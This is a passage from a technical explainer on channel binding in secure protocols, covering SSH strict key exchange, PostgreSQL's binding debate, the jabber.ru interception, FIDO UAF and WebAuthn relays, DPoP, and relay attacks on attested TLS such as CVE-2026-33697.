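OpenSSH's developers responded with an extension called strict key exchange. During the first key exchange, each side must end the connection if it receives a message that the exchange does not require, or a required message too many times. This stops the attacker from inserting messages. Each side must also reset its counts to zero after every "new keys" message, which removes any shift that inserted messages caused.

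Each side announces its support by adding a made-up algorithm name to its lists. An attacker can't remove the name unnoticed because the exchange hash covers the lists. A recipient can't tell whether the rules apply until the other side's list arrives, so it must then check that nothing came before that list.

The extension works only if both client and server support it, so a patched server is still vulnerable when an old client connects to it. Bäumer and colleagues contacted 33 software makers, and 28 of them had released a fix by February 2024. A scan on 5 January 2024 found more than 3.4 million patched servers. Around the same time, the monitoring group Shadowserver counted nearly 11 million vulnerable servers, about 52% of those it scanned, according to SC Media's *Novel Terrapin attack could impact millions of SSH servers*.

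Software support for the extension is now common. Miller's draft standard of November 2025 lists OpenSSH, PuTTY, Dropbear, Paramiko and the Go and Rust libraries, which all added it in 2023. In early 2026 the draft was still with its IETF working group. Miller advises developers to announce both the planned official name and OpenSSH's original one, because most installed software supports only the original.

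Strict key exchange forbids the messages missing from the exchange hash instead of adding them to it, and relies on each program to enforce the ban. In the slide deck *SSH*, Miller says this gives most of the benefits of a full transcript but a weaker guarantee. For instance, an attacker might add data to the end of a permitted message, and some software might not notice, whereas a hash of the full transcript would reveal the change.

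### Servers that accept forbidden messages

A program can break the new rules and still work in everyday use, because no honest client sends the forbidden messages. Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Finding SSH Strict Key Exchange Violations by State Learning*, tested ten SSH servers with software that infers a server's internal logic from its responses. The software tried every way of inserting up to two messages, drawn from 94 types, into a valid handshake, which came to 133,011 sequences for most kinds of key exchange.

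Seven of the ten servers broke the rules of strict key exchange. Three failed to block at least one type of forbidden message, and two enforced the ban for only some kinds of key exchange. Dropbear lifted the ban too early, after sending its own "new keys" message but before receiving the client's. An attacker could use this gap to make the server send replies that shifted its message count after the restart, which strict key exchange should prevent.

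In Tectia SSH, a commercial product, the fault allowed an attacker to log a victim in to the attacker's account, as in AsyncSSH. Restarting the counts made this attack easier. An attacker would otherwise have to delete a message for every one inserted, but the restart corrects the count, so a server that fails to enforce the ban may accept any number of insertions.

The most serious fault was in the SSH server of Erlang, a system common in telecommunications equipment. The server accepted a request to run a command during the handshake and carried it out once encryption began, before the client had logged in. Anyone who could reach the server could run programs on it. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. The makers of both products have released fixes.

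Bäumer and colleagues recommend that SSH check the full transcript. Some SSH messages can cross on the network, so the two sides may see them in different orders. The proposal therefore hashes each direction separately, with H_c covering everything the client sent and H_s everything the server sent. The client would include MAC(K_x, H_c, H_s) in its first encrypted request, where K_x is a key derived only for this purpose. The server would check the MAC and answer with one under a different key. If an attacker inserted an "ignore" message, the two sides would compute different hashes, even if the recipient's software had wrongly accepted the message.

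This would stop an intermediary from changing a handshake between two honest parties, but it would not have protected the Erlang servers. In that attack, the attacker is the client, so both sides see the same messages and their transcripts match. The server has to reject the forbidden request itself.

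## Binding to an endpoint or to a session: PostgreSQL and FIDO UAF

tls-exporter identifies a single connection, but many systems bind logins to the server's certificate, which all connections to that server share. This is endpoint binding, and its standard value is tls-server-end-point. In November 2025 the developers of PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, discussed whether it is good enough. The answer depends mainly on whether an attacker might steal the server's private key. A study published the same month examined similar bindings in FIDO UAF, a standard for logging in without passwords.

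### A hash of the certificate

Altman, Williams and Zhu defined tls-server-end-point in 2010, in the same standard as tls-unique. The client hashes the certificate it received during the handshake, and the server hashes its own. Both use the hash function from the certificate's signature algorithm, or SHA-256 if that function is MD5 or SHA-1. In a SCRAM login, the client puts the hash in the field that would otherwise hold the tls-unique value, and the client's proof covers that hash.

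The hash stays the same until the server changes its certificate, and anyone who connects can compute it. If an intermediary presents its own certificate, the client and server get different hashes, so a relayed login fails. But the hash can't distinguish two connections that use the same certificate.

The definition also assumes that every signature algorithm has one associated hash function. ML-DSA, a newer algorithm designed to resist quantum computers, has no single associated hash function. Janus (2025) reported in *Channel binding for post-quantum cryptography* that PostgreSQL logins with channel binding fail if the server's certificate uses ML-DSA, unless someone turns the binding off. Janus proposed SHA-256 as the default hash function for such certificates. Nico Williams (2025), who helped write the 2010 definition, replied that the IETF group responsible for TLS should handle the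 question.

### The jabber.ru interception

On 16 October 2023 an administrator of jabber.ru, a Russian chat service, got an expired-certificate error when connecting to it, although all the certificates on the server were current. ValdikSS (2023), in *Encrypted traffic interception on Hetzner and Linode targeting the largest Russian XMPP*, traced the expired certificate to an intermediary in the networks of the German data centres that hosted the service. The intermediary intercepted every connection to one of the service's ports, decrypted the traffic and re-encrypted it for the real server. The investigators found no sign of a break-in on the servers.

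The intermediary's certificates were valid, but Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, had issued them to someone who did not run the service. Snikket's *On the jabber.ru MITM attack* (2023) explains that anyone who can intercept and answer a server's traffic can easily get such a certificate, because automated authorities use that traffic to check who controls a domain. The intermediary's first certificate dated from April 2023. ValdikSS confirmed about 90 days of interception, starting in July. He suspected that German police had ordered it and considered an intrusion into both hosting companies less likely.

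The intermediary could read stored messages, download contact lists and send messages from users' accounts without knowing their passwords. It was discovered only because whoever ran it let a certificate expire.

Endpoint binding would have detected this attack. The intermediary's certificates differed from the real ones in contents and private key, so their hashes also differed. A client using SCRAM with tls-server-end-point would have sent a proof covering the hash of the intermediary's certificate, and the server would have rejected it. But jabber.ru had not turned on channel binding, and even if it had, users whose software did not support it would still have been exposed.

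Endpoint binding would not have detected an intermediary that had stolen the server's private key. The intermediary could have presented the genuine certificate, which is public, and the client and server would have computed the same hash. The attacker evidently had access to the hosting companies' networks, and someone with similar access to the machines might have been able to copy the key.

### What the PostgreSQL developers disagreed about

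On 20 November 2025, Neustradamus asked PostgreSQL's developers to support tls-exporter, citing the attack on jabber.ru. Neustradamus had also asked Mozilla to support it. PostgreSQL already supported SCRAM with tls-server-end-point. Heikki Linnakangas (2025) replied that this was enough to prevent such an attack if configured correctly, and asked what practical advantage tls-exporter had.

Jacob Champion (2025) answered that a binding to one connection works even if the attacker has the server's private key, as long as the attacker does not also have the SCRAM verifiers. These are the values that the server stores to check passwords. The outcome of a relayed login therefore depends on what the attacker holds:

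| What the intermediary holds | With tls-server-end-point | With tls-exporter |
|---|---|---|
| A certificate wrongly issued for the server's domain | Fails | Fails |
| The server's private key | Succeeds | Fails |
| The private key and the SCRAM verifiers | Succeeds | Attacker can log in |

In the second row, the intermediary has one TLS connection to the client and another to the server. Both connections use the same certificate but have different exporter values. In the third row, the intermediary plays the server's part in a SCRAM exchange with the client and recovers ClientKey from the client's proof, as the real server would. It can then compute its own proof for its connection to the real server, so it no longer needs to relay the client's.

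Linnakangas pointed out that the attacker at jabber.ru had used new certificates, not the server's private key. Champion agreed that endpoint binding would therefore have been sufficient in that case, and Linnakangas accepted that resisting a stolen key was an advantage in general.

Williams (2025) doubted that the advantage was worth much, because someone who can steal the private key can presumably steal the login credentials too. Champion replied that keys and database credentials often leak by different routes in modern systems, which run their components in separate containers. Williams conceded the point for leaks like Heartbleed, but called the loss of the key "still close enough to catastrophic".

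Both arguments depend on how an organisation arranges its servers. If one machine holds the TLS key and the password records, an attacker who breaks into it probably gets both. If a separate machine handles TLS, an attacker could get the key alone, and session binding would then make a real difference.

### Proxies and load balancers

In many large services, a separate load balancer accepts the clients' TLS connections, decrypts the traffic and distributes it among several servers, one of which handles the login. That server can easily get a copy of the public certificate and hash it. But it can't compute the exporter value, because the secret used to derive it exists only on the client and the load balancer. The load balancer would have to send the value for each connection, and the server would have to trust that it was correct.

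In the PostgreSQL discussion, Williams called this the main benefit of endpoint binding. It matters most for web applications, and Williams thought tls-exporter was almost certainly better for PostgreSQL. Champion agreed that most people probably wanted session binding by default, but noted that work on PostgreSQL was moving towards using proxies more. Some developers elsewhere want to retire tls-server-end-point. Williams objected that web applications need some form of endpoint binding, even if a new definition replaces the current one.

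The XMPP Standards Foundation's *XEP-0474* describes a chat service that outgrows its original server and moves TLS to a separate machine. The service can then offer only endpoint binding. Clients that recorded support for the stronger binding during earlier logins will wrongly treat the change as an attack and refuse to connect.

Endpoint binding can't distinguish a company's load balancer from a thief with the same private key, because both pass on the login and show the client the same certificate. Keeping the TLS key apart from the passwords therefore makes session binding both more necessary and harder to add.

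### Where the PostgreSQL proposal stands

PostgreSQL has no way for the client and server to agree on a type of binding. In *Negotiating the SCRAM channel binding type*, Linnakangas (2018) described the problem this causes when TLS libraries support different types. Java offered only tls-server-end-point, and GnuTLS only tls-unique. The client picked a type, and the login failed if the server didn't support it. PostgreSQL's developers dropped tls-unique before releasing it, which postponed the problem.

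It returned when Paquier (2022), in *Support tls-exporter as channel binding for TLSv1.3*, submitted a patch that Champion had mostly written. A new client that chose tls-exporter could not log in to an older server. Letting the client continue without binding would solve this, but an attacker could then cause a mismatch to remove the binding. Paquier suggested removing endpoint binding from the server, but Champion objected that proxies might need it. Paquier eventually marked the patch "returned with feedback", meaning it needed more work before the project could accept it.

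In 2025 Linnakangas invited new patches, but Champion and several others preferred to wait until the IETF published a standard for negotiating the binding type, because the existing proposals were still experimental. PostgreSQL's binding code still used the certificate hash in August 2026, when *Use explicit fetching of digests in channel binding* (Paquier, 2026) updated how the code obtains the hash function from newer versions of OpenSSL.

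*XEP-0440* (Schmaus and Molitor, 2020) lets a server that uses XMPP, the chat protocol behind jabber.ru, announce which types of channel binding it supports. An intermediary can replace this list with types that the client doesn't know. The client would then say that it doesn't support channel binding and log in without it.

The current version, from December 2025, requires every server that announces its channel-binding types to include tls-server-end-point. If that type is missing and a client supports none of the listed types, the client must treat the list as forged and abort the login. Schmaus and Molitor chose tls-server-end-point because almost any software can implement it, but they tell clients to use a stronger type, such as tls-exporter, whenever both sides support one.

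An attacker may still be able to force the weaker choice. An experimental standard by the XMPP Standards Foundation (2026) addresses an intermediary that uses different TLS versions on its two connections. If one connection supports tls-unique but not tls-exporter, and the other supports tls-exporter but not tls-unique, the only type they share is tls-server-end-point. This helps only an intermediary that holds the server's private key, since one with a different certificate would still fail the check.

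### How FIDO UAF signs a challenge

The Universal Authentication Framework (UAF) comes from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes alternatives to passwords. A user registers an authenticator, such as a phone that checks fingerprints, with a website. The authenticator creates a key pair and the website stores the public key. A later login has four steps:

1. The server sends a fresh challenge and an appId, which identifies the service.
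2. The client checks the appId and computes a final challenge, hash(appId, challenge, facetId, tlsData).
3. The authenticator checks the user's fingerprint or PIN, then signs the final challenge together with a nonce and a counter.
4. The server checks the signature with the stored public key.

The facetId lists the websites or apps for which the answer is valid, and tlsData holds an optional channel binding. UAF allows the client to bind to the server's certificate, to a hash of that certificate, or to the client's own key through either of two browser features, Channel ID or Token Binding. All four options identify an endpoint rather than a single connection.

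If the binding is missing or inadequate, an attacker can relay the real server's challenge to a client, as in the relayed bank login. Golaszewski and colleagues call this a challenge-reissuing attack. It makes the client a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. Checking the user's fingerprint doesn't prevent the attack, because the user is trying to log in, but to a different site.

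### Thirteen configurations

Golaszewski and colleagues tested UAF with the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer (CPSA). CPSA starts from one party's completed run of a protocol, plus assumptions about which keys are secret and which values are fresh. It then searches for every essentially different way the other parties and an attacker could have produced that run. If the search ends, it has found them all, and every search in this study ended.

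The security goal was that the client and server agree on the challenge, the server's identity, the appId and the details of the TLS connection, and that each protocol run on one side matches exactly one run on the other. An earlier analysis of UAF by Feng and colleagues assumed a perfect channel binding with a unique identifier for every connection, so it could not reveal weaknesses in the bindings that UAF actually offers.

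The new study covered registration and login in 13 configurations. The client's guarantees held in all of them. The server's guarantees held in only three, and the results were the same for registration and login:

| Binding in the client's answer | TLS 1.2 with RSA | TLS 1.2 with Diffie–Hellman | TLS 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Token Binding | Fails | Fails | Not tested |
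| Channel ID | Fails | Fails | Not tested |
| Hash of server's certificate | Fails | Holds | Not tested |
| Server's certificate | Fails | Holds | Not tested |
| tls-exporter | Not tested | Not tested | Holds |

The thirteenth configuration, a plain password over TLS 1.2 without UAF, also failed for the server. UAF does not officially support tls-exporter, which Golaszewski and colleagues added as a proposed improvement.

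Some failures in the table are easier to exploit than others. The RSA configurations fail because the client alone chooses the pre-master secret, the weakness the triple handshake attack exploited. Channel ID and Token Binding fail because the server has no guarantee that the client's binding key is unique to the connection or that an attacker hasn't stolen it. If the key is safe and the server checks that the other end of its own connection holds it, an ordinary intermediary still can't pass the check.

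Two of the three successful configurations use endpoint binding, even though Golaszewski and colleagues criticise UAF for binding only to endpoints. They warn that an attacker might move challenges between two simultaneous sessions of the same client and server, for example to reverse the order of two share trades, but they acknowledge complications such as the authenticator's counter. CPSA found no such attack in the two successful endpoint configurations.

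This is probably because the models exclude theft of the server's private key. Without the key, an attacker can't get inside a connection on which the client sees the genuine certificate, so they can't move a challenge into or out of it. The results therefore support Linnakangas's view of endpoint binding as long as the key is secret, but they do not test Champion's case.

### The attack on eBay's server

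Golaszewski and colleagues also carried out the attack on eBay's open-source UAF server, which the FIDO Alliance had certified. They wrote a basic client with simulated authenticators and a malicious server that passed messages between the client and eBay's server. The user tried to register an authenticator with the malicious server, which forwarded a challenge from eBay's server and registered the authenticator there instead. The malicious server then relayed a login challenge in the same way and logged in as the user.

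The attack relied on four assumptions:

- An honest user wants to communicate with the attacker's server.
- There is a legitimate UAF server that the attacker can reach.
- The attacker controls a subdomain of the legitimate server's address.
- The client does not use channel binding.

The third assumption is the most demanding. A client should reject a request if its appId does not belong to the site making it, so an unrelated malicious website can't simply copy the real server's appId. But an organisation can list several of its own addresses as trusted under one appId, and an attacker who takes over one of them can pass this check. Pereira and colleagues had earlier concluded that the appId check was enough for U2F, a related FIDO protocol, to meet its authentication goals. Golaszewski and colleagues consider the check a poor substitute for channel binding because the appId is public and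 an attacker may be able to spoof it.

eBay's server had a further fault. It checked the authenticator's signature but never examined the contents of the final challenge, so it would have ignored a wrong binding anyway. Golaszewski and colleagues reported the vulnerability in August 2023 and got no reply. eBay appears to have abandoned the software, so the demonstration says little about the security of eBay's own website. It does show that a product could pass certification without any channel binding. The FIDO Alliance listed 508 certified UAF implementations in September 2025, but the study did not examine how many of them have the same weakness.

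Golaszewski and colleagues identify three faults in the standard itself: channel binding is optional, a server may accept a binding that it can't verify, and the available bindings cover only endpoints. The FIDO Alliance accepted the first two deliberately because many clients did not support channel binding and a strict check would have locked out companies' inspection proxies. The researchers recommend making binding compulsory where relays are a serious threat, rejecting any binding the server can't verify, and using tls-exporter over TLS 1.3.

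### The rise and fall of Token Binding

Channel ID and Token Binding had a broader purpose than UAF. After a login, a website usually gives the browser a cookie, which the browser sends with each request to show that the user has logged in. Anyone who copies the cookie can normally use it. With Channel ID or Token Binding, the browser creates a key pair for each website and proves on every TLS connection that it holds the private key. The website can tie the cookie to that key, so a copied cookie doesn't work on another machine.

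Channel ID grew out of a 2012 proposal called origin-bound certificates. Engineers from Google and Microsoft developed its successor, Token Binding, and PayPal and the security-key maker Yubico also took part. The IETF published the main standards in October 2018, and Google's Chrome dropped support in version 70, released the same month. An older version of Microsoft's Edge supported Token Binding, but it never became common in browsers. WebAuthn, the web standard that lets sites use FIDO authenticators, had reserved an optional field for Token Binding but removed it in the standard's third version.

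Token Binding needed changes to the browser, the TLS software and the website. If a proxy handled TLS, it also had to identify to the website the key the client had used. The methods that have replaced parts of Token Binding send their proofs in ordinary web requests, so a proxy can forward them without taking part in the check.

### Origin checks in WebAuthn

WebAuthn is the basis of passkeys, which many websites now offer in place of passwords. It protects logins by binding them to the website's origin, which consists of the protocol, the domain name and the port. Each key pair belongs to one domain, and the browser refuses to use it for an unrelated one. When a site requests a login, the browser writes the challenge and the site's origin into a record. The authenticator signs

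authenticator data ‖ hash(challenge, origin, …)

where ‖ joins two strings and the authenticator data includes a hash of the domain for which the key is valid. The server checks the signature, the challenge, the domain and the origin.

This stops the usual phishing relay. If a user visits examp1e.com instead of example.com, the browser won't use the key for example.com. The user doesn't have to notice the wrong address, because the browser supplies the site's actual address.

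A subdomain can be more dangerous because, by default, a page at old.example.com may ask for a login with a key that belongs to example.com. The signed record includes the subdomain as the origin, so the server can reject the login, but only if it compares the full origin with a list of trusted addresses. A server that checks only the signature, as eBay's UAF server did, would accept the login.

This check is weaker than endpoint binding against an intermediary like the one at jabber.ru, because an origin is only a name. An intermediary with a wrongly issued certificate for the real domain can serve a page with the right origin, and the signature will be valid. WebAuthn also does not protect the session after login, so malware can steal the cookie. If the site still accepts passwords as a fallback, an attacker can ask the user for one.

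### DPoP and proof of possession

Apps often use an access token instead of a cookie. The token is a string that lets an app use a service on the user's behalf, under a widely used framework called OAuth, and like a cookie it normally works for anyone who has it. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which the IETF standardised in 2023, ties the token to a key pair that the app creates. The token, or the server's record of it, contains a hash of the public key. With each request, the app sends the token and a freshly signed proof containing:

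| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| jti | A unique identifier for the proof |
| htm | The type of request, such as GET or POST |
| htu | The address of the request, without any query |
| iat | The time at which the app created the proof |
| ath | A hash of the access token |
| nonce | A value from the server, if the server requires one |

A thief who has only the token can't produce a proof. A malicious server that receives a token and proof can't use them at another service, because the proof contains the wrong address.

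A DPoP proof does not cover the request body or most of the headers, so an intermediary that can decrypt the traffic could keep the proof and change the amount of a payment, for example. It could also replay the proof while it is still recent, unless the server remembers the identifiers it has seen. TLS normally prevents both attacks, but DPoP includes no value from the TLS connection, so it would not detect an intermediary with a valid certificate for the service.

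Malicious code inside an app that uses DPoP can request signatures even if it can't copy the private key. It can also prepare proofs with future dates and use them later from another machine, unless the server requires a nonce that the code can't predict. DPoP does not protect the login that comes before the token is issued. If an attacker tricks a user into approving access for the attacker's app, the server binds the new token to the attacker's key.

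### Device-bound session credentials

For browser cookies, the closest replacement for Token Binding is device-bound session credentials, which Google announced in 2024. When a user logs in, the browser creates a key pair, if possible inside a security chip from which the private key can't be extracted. The website stores the public key and issues a short-lived cookie, valid for perhaps a few minutes. When the cookie expires, the browser has to sign a challenge from the website to get a new one.

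Most of the website can keep using cookies as before, since only the login and renewal pages deal with the key. But a copied cookie still works until it expires. Token Binding would reject it immediately on a connection without the key.

Malicious software on the user's computer can keep the session alive for as long as it runs, because it can make the chip sign. If it is already there when the user logs in, it may be able to register a key that the attacker controls. A phishing relay defeats the protection more simply, because the attacker logs in to the real website with the victim's relayed password and code, and the website registers the key from the attacker's own browser.

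WebAuthn would stop that relay if the phishing site used a different domain, so the two methods complement each other. An intermediary with a valid certificate for the real domain could still get past both by relaying the WebAuthn login and then registering its own key for the session.

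## Attested TLS: proving which machine is at the other end

A TLS certificate shows a client whose server it has reached, but not what software the server runs or who can read its memory. Remote attestation is meant to supply this information. Hardware in the server signs a statement, called evidence, about the code the server has loaded, and the client checks it. Attested TLS combines this check with an ordinary TLS connection. It can fail in the same way as a login inside a tunnel, because genuine evidence can describe a machine other than the one at the other end of the client's connection.

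### What the hardware signs

A confidential virtual machine runs on a cloud company's hardware, but the processor encrypts its memory and keeps the company's software out. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP both work this way. The platform signs evidence about the virtual machine with an attestation key held outside it. The evidence contains measurements of the software, details of the platform, and a short field that the software inside the virtual machine fills in. AMD's firmware signs that field without interpreting it. Designers use the field for a nonce, a key or another value that ties the evidence to a connection.

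The client, or a verifier acting for it, checks that the signature traces back to the hardware maker, that the measurements match approved software, and that the field holds the expected value.

Private AI services are a prominent use of attested TLS. Meta runs the language model for WhatsApp's message summaries in confidential virtual machines and relies on attested TLS to protect the connection, a system that NCC Group (2025) reviewed. Alibaba Cloud sells confidential AI inference, and Apple offers something similar on its own chips. Attested TLS is also used for AI agents. *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) describes an agent that must prove what software it runs before another party sends it a secret, such as a decryption key.

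Attestation evidence doesn't replace a certificate. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel* (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026) explains that ordinary authentication establishes a server's network identity but gives no assurance about its software or hardware. Evidence gives that assurance but doesn't establish identity, since any number of machines can run the same approved software. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) points out that evidence also doesn't show what an AI agent is authorised to do.

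### Relaying genuine evidence

The simplest design puts only a nonce from the client in the evidence. An attacker can defeat it as follows:

1. The client connects to the attacker's machine, believing it to be the protected one, and sends a fresh nonce.
2. The attacker connects to a genuine protected machine and passes on the nonce.
3. The genuine machine puts the nonce in its evidence, and the hardware signs it.
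4. The attacker presents this evidence on its own connection to the client.
5. The client finds the evidence genuine and fresh, and sends its private data.

The attacker holds the keys for the client's connection, so it can read the data. It can then forward the request to the real service and return the real answer, so the client sees no sign that anything is wrong. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an endpoint-substitution relay.

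For this version the attacker must be able to redirect the client's traffic, get evidence from a genuine machine and present a TLS certificate that the client accepts. In some designs the protected machine makes its own certificate and the client relies on the evidence to authenticate it, so an attacker can make one too. If the client also requires a certificate from a recognised authority, the attacker has to steal the service's key or obtain a wrongly issued certificate, as attackers did for jabber.ru.

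Including the server's public key in the evidence lets the client compare it with the key in the certificate and reject an attacker who uses a different one. The relay still works if the attacker has the matching private key. The attacker can then complete the TLS handshake with the client, sign the transcript correctly and fetch fresh evidence from the genuine machine, which still uses the same key. The attacker does not have to forge anything or break the protected hardware's isolation while the client is connected.

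The stolen key is the one that signs the handshake. Sardar and colleagues call it ephemeral, but it is not the single-use secret from the Diffie–Hellman exchange. A software bug might leak it, or whoever installed it in the virtual machine at start-up might have a copy. Sardar and colleagues add that the key might have been predictable from the start, for example because two copies of a virtual machine began with the same random state. They cite a fault in some AMD Zen 5 processors, which could return poor random numbers while reporting success, but they don't claim that it has exposed a key in any attested TLS product.

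Anyone who steals a server's signing key can impersonate that server in ordinary TLS too. The theft matters more here because customers pay for confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the infrastructure operator. If the operator or its staff can obtain the key, attestation bound only to the key doesn't protect customers from them. PostgreSQL's developers faced the same choice when they compared binding a login to a certificate with binding it to one connection.

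### Seven values and three levels

In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, accepted at the European security conference ESORICS 2026, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet examined designs that deliver the evidence during the TLS handshake. They used ProVerif to test whether each of seven values that a server might put in its evidence binds that evidence to a connection's secret. Suppose a client accepts evidence on a connection with secret x, and a protected server produced the same evidence on a connection with secret y. The evidence is bound to the secret if x and y must be equal.

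Sardar and colleagues apply the test to three secrets, each of which depends on more of the handshake than the last:

| Level | Secret | Part of the handshake it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diffie–Hellman shared secret | The two public values |
| 2 | Secret behind the client's handshake key | All of the client's and server's hellos |
| 3 | Secret behind the client's application key | Everything from the client's hello to the server's finished message |

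A design that reaches one level also reaches those below it. Sardar considers level 3 the relevant one because the application key encrypts the client's private data. The handshake key encrypts only the client's final handshake messages, and the client derives that key before authenticating the server.

None of the seven values gets past level 1. The table combines the results in Sardar (2026) with a later list of where designers have used each value:

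| Value in the evidence | Highest level | Where used |
|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | None | Meta's earlier design |
| Separate nonce for attestation | None | – |
| Early exporter value | 1 | – |
| Server's public key | None | – |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter value | 1 | – |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | None | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, an industry prototype, Meta's updated design |
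| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter value | 1 | An earlier IETF draft |
| Proposed repair | 2 | – |

The public key reaches no level because the model lets the attacker obtain the private key. A nonce shows that the evidence is recent but contains nothing from the server's side of the connection. The early exporter does better because it covers the client's hello, which contains the client's half of the Diffie–Hellman exchange, but it still covers nothing that the server sends.

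Sardar and colleagues propose a repair that adds a new binding value and changes the message carrying the server's signature. They doubt that any design of this kind can reach level 3 without further assumptions. The difficulty is that the server sends its evidence alongside its certificate, whereas the application keys depend on a transcript that includes both the certificate and the server's later finished message. The server would therefore need to know the keys before producing the evidence, even though it can't compute them without that evidence.

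The model covers only cases where the server provides the evidence, only the server authenticates itself, and the parties don't use a pre-shared key. Sardar and colleagues also started from a version that already resisted diversion attacks, which send the client to a server it did not intend to reach. An earlier study by Sardar, Moustafa and Aura had found those attacks but not the relays. The model includes weak hash functions and weak Diffie–Hellman groups, but Sardar and colleagues say that the published vulnerabilities don't depend on either.

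The security company Trail of Bits reviewed Meta's system at length without using formal methods and did not find the relay. TLS also has no standard field for an attestation nonce, so Cocos AI put it in the field for the server's name, and Contrast later used the one for protocol names.

### CVE-2026-33697 and the later advisories

Sardar and colleagues first reported the problem to a vendor on 7 October 2025, and the vendor acknowledged it on 14 December. The researchers informed the IETF on 11 January 2026. Cocos AI had publicly acknowledged the limits of its own design on 27 February, and its *TLS and TEEs* describes both the findings and those limits.

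Cocos AI issued a security advisory on 23 March. The public CVE database and the European Union's vulnerability database both listed the flaw three days later. The title of its CVE entry, CVE-2026-33697, specifies relay attacks "via extracted ephemeral TLS keys".

More advisories followed in the summer. Sardar and colleagues had published this list by September, with severity on the usual scale of 0 to 10:

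| Date in 2026 | Product | Fault | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March | Cocos AI | Relay with an extracted TLS key | 7.8 (7.5 in the CVE database) |
| 29 July | Contrast | Relay | 7.4 |
| 16 August | Cocos AI | Evidence tied to the wrong session, on Intel TDX | 9.1 |
| 16 August | Cocos AI | Software can accept evidence with an empty binding field, on AMD | 9.1 |
| 24 August | Contrast | Policies miss some substituted software images | 9.0–10.0 |
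| 3 September | Privasys, five packages | Evidence not bound to the TLS session | 7.4 each |
| 6 September | Privasys | Diversion | 7.4 |
| 6 September | Privasys | Machine's state can change between check and use | 6.3 |

Sardar and colleagues count 14 published vulnerability entries, three of which describe the original Cocos AI flaw in different databases. The most severe entries involve faults other than a simple relay. An empty binding field is a programming error that would be dangerous under any design, and a policy that overlooks a substituted image has little to do with TLS. The list therefore shows that attested TLS products are immature, but it makes the relay alone look more damaging than it is.

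They also list 26 expected CVEs, with estimated scores from 6.3 to a possible 10. These estimates are preliminary and still under review. The developers have confirmed some of the CVEs, and several seem to match advisories in the table, so adding the two lists would count some flaws twice.

Sardar and colleagues compare the CVE's score of 7.5 with Heartbleed's identical score. The comparison is a poor guide to practical risk, because anyone on the internet could exploit Heartbleed against a vulnerable server, whereas this relay normally requires a stolen key and control over the client's traffic.

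Several projects have dropped the vulnerable design. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its prototype on 22 July, and the editors of the IETF draft behind it withdrew the document the next day. Privasys moved to attestation after the handshake in September. According to Sardar and colleagues, Contrast and Meta's system were still vulnerable that month.

Other companies accepted the finding but disagreed about the remedy. *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link* (Kolga and Albers, 2026), written for Google Cloud and the security company Fr0ntierX, proposes protecting the key with SVSM, a more privileged software layer inside AMD's confidential virtual machines. This would make stealing the key harder but would not change what the evidence is bound to.

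Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, stresses that the fault lies in one way of building the protocol, not in the hardware. His company, Anjuna, sells a different approach, which attests each machine first, gives a shared secret to those that pass, and then uses the secret to set up the private connection. A machine without the secret can't connect, so relaying evidence doesn't help an attacker at that stage. But a stolen copy of the secret would let an attacker in, much as a stolen TLS key does. The attestation step also needs its own sound binding, or an attacker could relay a genuine machine's evidence and receive the secret in its place.

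### The case for attestation during the handshake

*Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026) still proposes delivering evidence during the handshake, which is known as early attestation. Its main attraction is that the TLS library checks both the server's identity and its software before the application can send anything, so the application needs no new code. If the evidence comes later, an application may send private data before the server's software has been checked, because its programmer forgot to make it wait.

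Their August 2026 draft uses a binding value that is not among the seven in the study. Both sides compute:

base = Expand(0, "attestation base", hash(client's hello, server's hello))

binder = Expand(base, "attestation", hash(server's public key))

Here the secret input to Expand, the TLS 1.3 key-derivation function, is a string of zeros, so anyone who can see the two hellos and knows the server's public key can compute the binder. The hardware signs the binder as part of the evidence, and the client compares it with the one it computes itself.

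Sheffer and colleagues argue that this resists relays as well as an exporter value would. The two hellos contain fresh nonces and key-exchange values from both sides, so neither side alone can make two connections match. This makes the binder "contributive", in the terms used for the triple handshake attack. They say the binder doesn't have to be secret, because an eavesdropper who copies the hellos doesn't know the private values behind them and can't complete a connection.

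The critics think a binding value must depend on a secret that the two ends share. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, a message to the IETF's TLS group about the study, argues that evidence can be relayed unless an exporter binds it to the connection. Sardar reports two proofs that the early-attestation draft fails to reach level 3, one with ProVerif and one on paper in a more detailed mathematical model. Sardar also says some members of the IETF group have reproduced the vulnerability.

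In practice, much depends on where the TLS software runs. Suppose an attacker has stolen the server's signing key and completes a handshake with the client. The attacker can compute the binder for that connection but needs a genuine machine to sign it. A protected machine that runs TLS internally should sign binders only for its own handshakes. Its hello message contains its own Diffie–Hellman value instead of the attacker's, so its binder is different and the relay fails despite the stolen key.

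However, Sheffer and colleagues say that TLS typically runs outside the protected environment, which only holds the key and signs what it receives. Whoever controls the surrounding computer can then submit any binder. The draft tells the protected environment to check that the binder was made with its own public key, but an attacker with the stolen private key uses the same public key. An exporter value would not solve this by itself, because the attacker is one end of the client's connection and can compute that value and submit it for signing too.

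The draft requires the key to be created inside the protected environment and never to leave it, but doesn't explain how a client could know this. If this assumption holds, the draft's claim to stop relays is plausible. Sardar and colleagues ask what happens when it fails, which is a fair question for a technology meant for untrusted surroundings. Sheffer and colleagues say their own design still needs formal validation.

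### Attestation after the handshake

The main alternative is to complete an ordinary TLS handshake before attestation. In *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), one side then requests evidence from the other, which sends it in an exported authenticator. An exporter value binds the evidence to the connection.

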